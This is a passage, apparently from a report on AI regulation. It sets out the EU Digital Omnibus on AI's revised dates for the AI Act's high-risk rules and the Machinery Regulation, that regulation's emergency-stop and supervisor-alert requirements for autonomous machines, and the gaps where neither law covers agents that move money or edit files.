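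Lawmakers gave that delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates and changed how the Act applies to machinery, which has its own law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
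| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 and the other high-risk rules, for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in certain regulated products, and equivalent AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

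Other high-risk systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A provider that replaces the model inside an agent may lose this exemption.

In September 2025 industry groups asked the EU to postpone the Machinery Regulation's provisions on AI and cybersecurity, arguing in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) that companies and authorities might interpret them differently. The Digital Omnibus kept the January 2027 date, but it removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act and obliged the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. AI-controlled machinery will therefore have to meet the new machinery rules without those additions for about a year and a half.

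The Machinery Regulation is more specific about stopping than Article 14. Its basic rules for emergency stops match those in the ISO standard, including the exception for machines that an emergency stop would not make safer. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, much as an agent's stop channel has to reach its sub-agents. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard or prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the order.

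Some rules apply specifically to autonomy and machine learning. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, explains that autonomous mobile machines must send alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart them. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* identifies two features that bring a product under certification by an outside body: safety functions that rely on machine learning, and behaviour that evolves by itself. The strictest check therefore applies where AI provides the protection, which is the right place for it because a fault there could leave people with no other protection.

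Neither law covers every agent that can do serious harm. The Machinery Regulation applies to an agent that drives a robot arm but not to one that only moves money or edits files, since a machine must have a moving part. The AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, so an assistant that tidies an inbox would probably not count as high-risk, even if it had permission to delete every email.
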